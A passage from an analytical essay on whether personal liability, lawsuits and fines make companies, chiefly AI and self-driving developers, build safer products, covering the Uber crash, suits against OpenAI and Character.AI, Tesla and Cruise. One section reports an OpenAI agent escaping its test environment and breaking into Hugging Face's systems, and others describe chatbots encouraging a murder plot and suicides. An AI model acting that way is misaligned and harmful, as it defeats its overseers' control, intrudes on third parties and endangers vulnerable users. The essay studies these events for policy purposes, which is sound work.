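Indemnification removes most of that threat. If the company promises to pay her penalty, its expected cost rises by $3 million, but hers falls to about $530,000, and she launches early again.

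Delaware lets companies promise to indemnify directors and officers who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. In a suit by an outsider, the company can pay for damages, settlements and fines as well as legal fees. In a suit on the company's behalf, it can generally pay only the legal fees, because otherwise it would be returning the damages to the person who owed them.

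Insurance fills that gap. A typical directors and officers (D&O) policy has up to three parts. The first pays the individual when the company can't or won't, for instance because it is bankrupt. The second reimburses the company for indemnifying its executives, and the third covers the company's own liability, usually in suits by investors. Many D&O policies exclude claims for bodily injury, but a company's general liability policy often covers its executives for those.

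These arrangements are very effective at protecting the people they cover. In a 2006 article, Black, Cheffins and Klausner found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money. Outside directors sit on the board but don't work for the company. Two of the cases followed the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, where the losses far exceeded the available insurance.

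Insurers could still encourage good conduct by charging careless companies more, monitoring them, or refusing to cover fraud. Law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers to find out whether insurers did this. In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), they concluded that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance substantially weakens the deterrent effect of shareholder lawsuits.

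Baker and Griffith found that underwriters asked about a company's culture and governance and charged riskier companies more, but the difference was too small to change how a large company behaved. The insurers hardly monitored companies after selling them a policy, partly because the managers who chose the insurer didn't want a supervisor. Policies excluded fraud, but usually only after a final court ruling. Nearly every case settled before then, so the insurers normally paid.

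Malpractice insurance similarly weakens doctors' incentives, but doctors can still lose their licence. Executives also face penalties that nobody can take on for them, such as prison or a ban on running a company. A very large case may exceed a policy's limit, and some penalties can't be insured. British financial regulators forbid firms to pay their employees' fines or to insure anyone against them, so Abarca's £81,620 fine probably cost him more than many far larger American settlements have cost the directors who agreed to them.

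### Whether personal exposure changes what executives do

The best evidence comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), a study of nineteenth-century New England banks by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran. Managers of these banks could lose personal property if their bank failed. New marriage laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two similar bankers could therefore stand to lose very different amounts, depending on when they married.

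Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest for managers who had wealthy wives and so gained the most protection. None of the managers had modern liability insurance, so the study shows how personal liability can affect risk-taking when the company doesn't absorb it.

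Modern evidence is weaker. Barzuza and Smith (2014) found that companies incorporated in Nevada, which gives executives unusually strong protection from lawsuits, were 30% to 40% more likely to publish accounts that they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, and Barzuza and Smith concluded that Nevada attracts companies already prone to such errors, so its law may not have made anyone more careless.

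Two regulators run the Senior Managers Regime. One of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, evaluated it in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the firms had a motive to please their regulator, and there was no similar group of firms outside the regime to compare them with. The other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in 2019 that banks were taking accountability more seriously, but that many could not explain what misconduct would look like in their own business.

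Neither review measured whether banks caused less harm. The regime may have worked mainly by making managers keep better records and ask more questions, which could be useful even if regulators rarely fined anyone. It could also produce paperwork that protects only managers. In 2025 the British government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to the car, a Volvo, and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

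| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It repeatedly changed the classification, among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

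Much of this followed from Uber's choices. Its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which made her path harder to predict. Engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking at false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations.

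Vasquez was not watching the road. Investigators found that a television show was streaming on her phone and that she had looked down for about a third of the trip. They named her distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, its weak supervision of test drivers, and its failure to guard against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

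In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced, without a detailed explanation, that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the safety driver, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors charged no one who had designed the software, disabled the automatic emergency braking or removed the second driver.

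Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. It stopped testing on public roads for about nine months, and when it resumed, it put two people in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber changed the design even though no designer or executive faced charges. But the crash had made news around the world and Arizona had suspended Uber's testing, so the company had other strong reasons to act.

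### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, and it is also trying to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts. Four allege unfair or deceptive business practices, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Every count except fraudulent misrepresentation is against Altman as well as OpenAI.

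The claim against Altman depends mainly on his own involvement. The complaint alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release. It also alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned that Google was about to launch a new model and moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine later used, to the day before. According to the complaint, safety testing that should have taken months took a week, and when safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them".

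Florida also accuses Altman of misleading OpenAI's board. At a meeting in December 2022, he allegedly said a safety panel had approved many features of an upcoming model, but when the board asked for proof, it learned that some had not been approved. In 2023 he allegedly told OpenAI's president that its lawyers considered a safety review unnecessary for a new model. The company's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

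Most of this comes from press reports, particularly an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, and from testimony in another lawsuit. The complaint doesn't identify a witness who saw Altman overrule the safety staff. To prove he did, Florida will probably need emails or sworn testimony from people involved. Florida courts have held that an individual is liable for a company's deceptive practices only if they took a direct part.

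Florida has asked for damages from OpenAI and Sam Altman, including punitive damages, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. "Wilful" is a low standard here because it covers anyone who should have known the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, believes Altman and the company could owe billions of dollars, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

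As in the Meta trials, the total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. One maximum penalty for each of 50,000 children would total $500 million. The complaint values OpenAI at $850 billion, so that would be less than 0.1% of the company's value, but it would ruin almost any individual. Delaware law would let OpenAI pay Altman's legal costs, and perhaps some of what he owed if he had acted in good faith.

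OpenAI told NPR that it has built strong protections for minors into its products, including age prediction, a more protective version for anyone who may be under 18, and parental controls. Its first step in court, on 2 July, was to move the suit to federal court, arguing that one count depended on a federal children's privacy law. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling* reports that Florida called this "preposterous".

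The federal judge decided that she had no jurisdiction and returned the case to the state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September Florida asked that court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what the state wants while the case continues:

- OpenAI must not develop new models without independent safety guardrails.
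- Minors in Florida must not be able to use ChatGPT.
- OpenAI must stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.
- ChatGPT must stop using human-like language and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

Florida's lawyers used Altman's public warnings about AI in their motion, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier added that Altman could support the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. No ruling on the motion was public by early December 2026.

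Altman may have a defence that OpenAI lacks. He lives in California, and a Florida court needs a basis for jurisdiction over him personally. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a convenience store clerk in Florida who had been attacked at work sued the chain's chief executive for failing to provide enough security. Florida's Supreme Court ruled that she could not sue him in Florida over decisions he had made for the company in another state. The ruling left room for exceptions such as fraud or other intentional misconduct. That may be one reason the complaint describes Altman as so closely and knowingly involved, though it doesn't name him in the fraud count.

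Uthmeier's office has also been conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI since the spring of 2026, over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people in April 2025. The office opened the investigation after prosecutors read the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT, according to a press release from the Florida Attorney General. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes more than 270 messages, in which the accused gunman allegedly discussed weapons, timing and places on campus.

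OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found online and did not encourage a crime. In a private suit over the same shooting, the company also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A prosecution would be difficult because helping someone commit a crime is normally an offence only if the helper intended to help, and it would be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting. Uthmeier seems to want stronger law. *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) reported in September that he would push for new legislation while the investigation continued. Texas has since joined Florida in suing Altman personally as well as OpenAI (*Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*,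 Law360).

### Who gets the blame

In the Uber case, personal liability fell on the person with the least power over the design. Elish had described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), before the grand jury indicted Vasquez. She discussed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France jet. Public accounts of both stressed human error, although confusing instruments and automation had helped cause the operators' mistakes.

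The person closest to an accident is the easiest to convict, because a video of someone looking at a phone is much clearer evidence than records of two years of design meetings. If blame usually falls on that person, more prosecutions of individuals could make products less safe. Uber, for example, could have treated the crash as one employee's failure and simply hired a more attentive driver.

One answer, used in the Senior Managers Regime, is to name a senior person as responsible in advance. If Arizona had required Uber to name an executive responsible for the safety of its road tests, that executive would have had to approve removing the second driver and switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. After the crash, investigators would have asked first whether those approvals were reasonable.

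A company might name someone with a senior title but no power. The regime guards against this by requiring regulators to approve senior managers, and *Park* protects an executive who was powerless. Neither safeguard is complete. At TSB, for example, regulators fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive.

### Responsibility in large teams

A second difficulty is that hundreds of people may shape a model, each making a small, reasonable choice, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. One team selects the training data, another trains the model to be agreeable, a third decides how long to test it, and none of them intends the outcome. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that instructions from the developer, the user and other software can combine to produce behaviour that neither the developer nor the user could have predicted. The philosopher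 Andreas Matthias called the result a "responsibility gap" in 2004.

Krook describes a man who told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him he could do it. Police caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Under English law, a human friend who gave the same encouragement would probably have committed a crime, but only the man was convicted.

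Krook would close the gap by holding developers responsible for public harm and systemic risks through corporate governance rules and offences that don't require intent. This resembles the responsible corporate officer doctrine. A court would only have to determine who had the authority to stop the release, without tracing the harm to one engineer's decision.

Holding executives liable without proof of fault makes cases easier to prove, but an executive could be convicted over a flaw that a careful person would have missed. A $250 fine for such a mistake is tolerable, but a prison sentence is much harder to justify. The British test of reasonable steps is fairer, though regulators have to know which steps are reasonable. That is harder for AI than for banking, because banks have had decades to work it out and AI developers still disagree about how to test a model.

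### Whether able people would avoid safety roles

Personal liability may also discourage the people who are most needed. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing an investigation by concealing a theft of data from the company. He received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge the person who was Uber's chief executive when the theft happened. Many security officers worried that they could be prosecuted next, although Sullivan was convicted for concealing the theft, not for failing to prevent it.

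A safety researcher might reasonably prefer to work on something else if she could be taken to court over a model she had tested. She might also avoid writing down her doubts. Higher pay or better insurance could persuade her to return, but insurance would shift the cost back to the company and weaken the deterrent.

The risk depends on where the law places responsibility. If the head of safety is liable for every accident, cautious people will refuse the job and reckless ones may take it. If the person who approves the release is liable, safety staff become more useful, because that person needs their evidence to show that the decision was reasonable. A written objection would then protect the researcher who made it, and an executive who ignored it would risk liability. On Florida's account of the GPT-4o launch, the staff who asked for more time would have had no reason to fear liability,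 and Altman would have had to explain why a week was enough.

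## Have lawsuits and fines changed AI products so far?

AI companies have changed several products after lawsuits or orders from regulators, in most cases before paying anything. It is harder to tell why, because a death that leads to a lawsuit usually also leads to news reports, political hearings and worried customers, and any of these might have prompted the changes on its own.

### The dispute over product liability

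In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that makers of widely sold ordinary products already have two reasons to make them safe, because customers avoid products they know to be dangerous and regulators set standards. Liability can therefore improve safety only where these fall short. It is also expensive, since each dollar a victim receives through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. The studies they reviewed, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, gave little sign that lawsuits had made these products safer.

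The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the evidence was far too thin for so broad a conclusion. They also objected that the economists had left out one purpose of the law, which is to let an injured person make a wrongdoer answer for the injury. That power has value even if the number of accidents stays the same.

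Polinsky and Shavell were most sceptical of liability where customers and regulators already push companies effectively to make safe products. Neither group puts much pressure on chatbot companies yet, because users can't easily judge how a model will behave in a crisis and most AI statutes are new. So even by Polinsky and Shavell's argument, liability can contribute more to the safety of chatbots than to the safety of cars.

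Strict liability could still do more harm than good. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University who, like Ramakrishnan, fears that it would hold back AI systems that help people on balance.

The main cases so far are as follows.

| Case | Harm | Legal claim or action | Sum | What the company changed |
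|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old, 2024 | Product liability, negligence | Undisclosed settlement, 2026 | Limits on sexual content for minors, October 2024; no open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old, 2025 | Product liability, negligence | Undecided | Parental controls, September 2025; age prediction, January 2026 |
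| *Benavides v. Tesla* | One death and one serious injury, 2019 | Defective design, failure to warn | $243m, under appeal | More warnings, December 2023; Autopilot name dropped in California, early 2026 |
| Cruise | Pedestrian dragged by a driverless car, 2023 | Suspended permit; fines over incomplete reports | $2.1m in fines | Software recall, November 2023; service closed, December 2024 |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Break-in by an AI agent, July 2026 | State investigations | None yet | A review, with a promise to publish the results |

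### Character.AI and the Garcia ruling

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbot characters, most of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had long, intimate conversations with these characters before his suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app is a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of age checks, for instance, but not over an opinion a character expressed.

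The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Law professor Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more suits. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope", or that the suits might overwhelm the AI industry.

Garcia had reason to sue Google too, which had licensed some of Character.AI's technology and rehired both of its founders in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024. The families' lawyers also claimed that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google before they left in 2021 (Fortune, 2026). If that claim had succeeded, the families could have collected from one of the world's richest companies as well as from a start-up that was losing money.

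In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. eWeek's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* notes that the terms are secret, so other developers can't use them to estimate what a similar death would cost them. The Colorado agreements still needed a judge's approval at the end of July, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026).

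Character.AI changed its product long before the settlement. On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later, on 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, with the limit falling over time. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also introduced age checks and planned to let teenagers keep making videos and stories with the characters.

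The under-18 chat ban cost Character.AI revenue, but probably little compared with the claims against it. Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, told The Verge that less than 10% of users reported being under 18, in an interview reposted as techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The company's revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If minors brought in a tenth of that, losing all of them would cost about $530,000 a month, and a single $10 million settlement would equal about 19 months of that loss. The true share of minors may have been higher, since children lie about their age, but teenagers tend to spend less than adults.

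The benefit may also have been smaller than it looks. Anand said that earlier restrictions had already driven some minors to other platforms, "which are not as safe". A lawsuit against one company protects fewer children if its competitors don't expect to be sued.

### The sale of Character.AI in bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its accounts don't support the conclusion that lawsuits destroyed the company. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Even its highest monthly revenue was $4.2 million below that average, which excludes legal costs. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy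 Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal problems.

The bankruptcy also shows how little might have been left for victims if they had sued only the start-up. In early December an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with $24.7 million in cash and some other consideration, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A judge had yet to approve either sale. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The two bids total $44.7 million in cash, which would cover four settlements of $10 million.

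The company is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). People with old claims could seek a share of the sale money, but the buyer would take the app without the debts. The buyer would still be liable for new injuries, though it might have few assets to lose. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company that made the opening $10 million bid was one day old at the time.

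The app's conversation records are among the assets for sale. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have objected. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes Maryland's complaint that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears". The financial pressure of bankruptcy can create a new risk for the same users whose injuries led to the lawsuits.

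### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued, but a good deal else happened in those weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | The Raines sue, and the New York Times publishes Adam's story. OpenAI says it will soon introduce parental controls |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who are reviewing OpenAI's planned reorganisation, write to it about the safety of children |
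| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission orders OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies to provide information about companion chatbots |
| 16 September | Adam's father testifies in the Senate. OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches the parental controls |

OpenAI announced the controls before the regulators and senators acted, which suggests that they didn't prompt the announcement. But the lawsuit and the newspaper story appeared on the same day, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI was responding to liability or publicity. OpenAI is also unlikely to have planned the controls from scratch in an afternoon, so the suit may have hastened something already under discussion.

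Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off certain features and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress. These controls don't help a teenager whose parents don't know about the account. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which users were under 18 and giving them a more restricted version, without relying on parents. Adults such as Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT brought on their psychosis, need different protection.

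For them, the model's behaviour matters more. In October 2025 OpenAI said that an update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, had cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users. Most of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and very few will ever sue, so better answers would save the company much less in damages than they are worth to users.

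Customers pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction at least once. Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, a model that critics considered far too eager to please. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, before the Raines sued, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many people complained that they missed its warmth. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This episode counts against the idea that the market will make chatbots safe, since customers wanted a quality that the plaintiffs call a defect.

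OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. It told the court in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Claims have since multiplied, with more than 20 suits pending in June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). That month a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). A later suit alleges that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for a woman to reduce the medication keeping her alive (*OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, Law360). Parental controls wouldn't have prevented that, so OpenAI's expected liability now depends on much more than how it treats teenagers.

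### Tesla's Autopilot verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury awarded damages over a product's design. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

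Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden part of the system by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads.

In August 2025 the jury found the design defective and the warnings inadequate. It valued the losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of the blame, or about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has appealed.

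If the award stands, Tesla will pay about 1.9 times the victims' losses. Under Shavell's formula, that total would be right if Tesla had to pay in about 53% of comparable accidents. Nobody outside the company can say whether it does. Tesla won two earlier jury trials in California and has settled other cases on confidential terms.

Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer in the Benavides case. A company that expected to owe $243 million if it lost would refuse that offer only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25%, leaving aside legal fees and the effect on other cases. Tesla probably either expected a smaller award or was confident of winning. Either way, the verdict gave it a reason to raise its estimate of what the next case could cost, and it settled two other suits the following month.

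Changes to Autopilot have followed regulators' actions more closely than the verdict. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update that gave inattentive drivers more warnings, because the federal road safety agency had concluded that Autopilot's controls weren't sufficient. The agency later opened an inquiry into whether the update worked.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) separately accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 an administrative judge proposed a 30-day suspension of the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV gave Tesla time to correct its marketing, and in February 2026 it announced that the company had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in California and would avoid a suspension. Buyers registered about 180,000 new Teslas in the state in 2025, so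 a 30-day suspension would have affected roughly 15,000 cars.

Tesla also stopped including Autopilot as standard on new cars in the US in January 2026. It may have been responding to the verdict, but it also had a commercial motive, because without a free system more buyers might pay a monthly fee for its more advanced one.

### Cruise's lost permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

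California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, before the company was fined. The DMV said that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at its first meeting with the agency.

| Authority | Date | Reason | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
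| Federal road safety agency | September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5m |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | A false report | $500,000 |

Together, the fines come to about $2.1 million. GM lost roughly $3.5 billion on Cruise in 2023, or $9.5 million a day, so the fines equaled about five hours of losses. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million.

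Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. Within two days it stopped all driverless operations in the United States, including in states that had not ordered it to. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. The chief executive resigned, nine other leaders lost their jobs, and Cruise dismissed about a quarter of its staff. GM closed the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

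The suspension doesn't explain all of this. GM cited growing competition and the time and money a robotaxi business would need, and a company losing billions might have given up anyway. But the order of events is clearer here than for the chatbots. Cruise kept its taxis running after the crash and the publicity about it, and stopped after the DMV acted. The fines can't have caused the recall, which came more than six months before the first fine.

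Like Meta's privacy penalty, Cruise's fines were for what the company had said, not for its product. To get its permit back, however, Cruise would have had to convince the DMV that its cars were safe. A drawback of suspension is that it also takes away a service that might be safer than human drivers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said it would review the incident with outside advisers and publish a technical report (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

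Product liability fits this case badly, because OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone. Hugging Face might sue for negligence, but that would be difficult because its losses were largely financial. In a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published on 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could show that it could control them. They wrote that OpenAI had not known its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

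Alabama followed with a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

An order to stop the tests could reduce the risk from testing but increase the risk of releasing a dangerous model, because developers use the tests to check before release whether a model can carry out attacks. A penalty that makes testing more expensive may also lead developers to test less. The states' demand partly avoids this problem because OpenAI could resume testing once it had better controls.

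### The largest penalties in AI laws

Legislators have begun to set penalties specifically for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have set those limits at $10 million and $30 million.

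The European Union's AI Act ties maximum fines to a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company that engages in a prohibited practice, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation, can be fined up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is usually 3% or €15 million, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

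Such a penalty deters less when complying costs more. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could save $200,000 in staff time by not reporting an incident. It could also skip the two-month safety test from the earlier example, which its own framework promises but which costs $5 million and delays $100 million in profit. The table shows how likely the maximum penalty must be before obeying the law becomes cheaper.

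| Law | Largest penalty for one violation | Chance needed to make reporting worthwhile | Chance needed to make the test worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m | 20% | Not even 100% is enough |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | 20% | Not even 100% is enough |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | About 7% | Not even 100% is enough |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $600m | About 0.03% | 17.5% |

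The American penalties may therefore be large enough to get companies to file reports, but they are far too small to outweigh the cost of a long delay. Even Character.AI, shortly before its bankruptcy, was spending $1 million on computing every four or five days. A court might count several violations, as the juries did with Meta, but the developer in the example would have to commit 105 violations in California before the penalties equaled what it gained by skipping the test.

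Raising the penalty would not be enough by itself, because SB 53 mostly holds developers to their own frameworks. A developer that skips a test it promised to run has broken the law, but it may not have if it never made the promise. Heavier penalties would therefore give cautious companies a reason to promise less.

The maximum European fine is large enough to influence even the decision to run the test. But actual fines may be lower, because the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. If it typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, $60 million, the developer would save money by skipping the test even if it was certain to be fined. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost a developer much more than a fine, as Cruise's suspension did.

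### What caused the changes

Damages already paid explain almost none of the changes to these products. Character.AI and OpenAI acted on the day they were sued or soon after, Tesla's recall came 20 months before the Benavides verdict, and Cruise changed its software before any fine. Expected liability could still have influenced these changes, because a company can respond to a lawsuit long before it loses one.

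The companies' own explanations don't show whether lawsuits led them to change their products. When Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors, it referred to "recent news reports raising questions" and to questions from regulators. The statement, quoted by Boyle for the website Movieguide, didn't mention the lawsuits. But a company being sued has good reason not to say the plaintiffs were right to demand a change. American courts generally don't accept a later safety improvement as proof of earlier fault, but California makes an exception for strict product liability, so a defendant there has to be careful about what it says.

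Legislators were also acting. California had enacted a law on companion chatbots two weeks before Character.AI's announcement, and the day before it, two US senators introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The company may have been complying early with a rule it expected to face anyway. If so, Polinsky and Shavell would credit regulation for the change.

The lawsuits, though, led to part of that regulation. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues in its *Litigation Case Study* that the suits against Character.AI helped inspire the chatbot bills introduced in seven states in 2025. Adam Raine's father and Garcia both testified in the Senate. The group wants the suits to look influential, and news reports alone would probably have prompted some of these bills. Still, the families' complaints contained conversations that reporters and legislators could quote, and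 much less would have been public without the suits.

The Tesla case gives firmer evidence of this. The plaintiffs wanted data that the car had recorded just before the crash, which Tesla said it couldn't find. Their expert recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. A customer comparing cars could never have obtained that data, and a regulator might not have looked for it in an individual crash.

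Polinsky and Shavell ask how much safer a product becomes when liability is added to market forces and regulation. If customers and regulators get some of their information from lawsuits, the argument that liability adds little is weaker, because removing it would also make the market and regulation less effective. Their question about cost remains, since a public investigation might uncover the same facts for less money. Regulators can also act faster. California's DMV took three weeks to act against Cruise, while the Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash.

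Researchers could learn more by comparing developers that face different liability, as Akey and Appel did with polluting plants. The EU's revised product liability rules could allow a similar comparison between safeguards in Europe and the United States. If developers gave European users stronger safeguards than American users, and no other European rule required the difference, liability would be the likely reason. But a developer that finds it cheaper to run one version everywhere would give Americans the same protection, and the comparison would show no effect even though the law had worked.

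## What would make unsafe design cost more than it earns?

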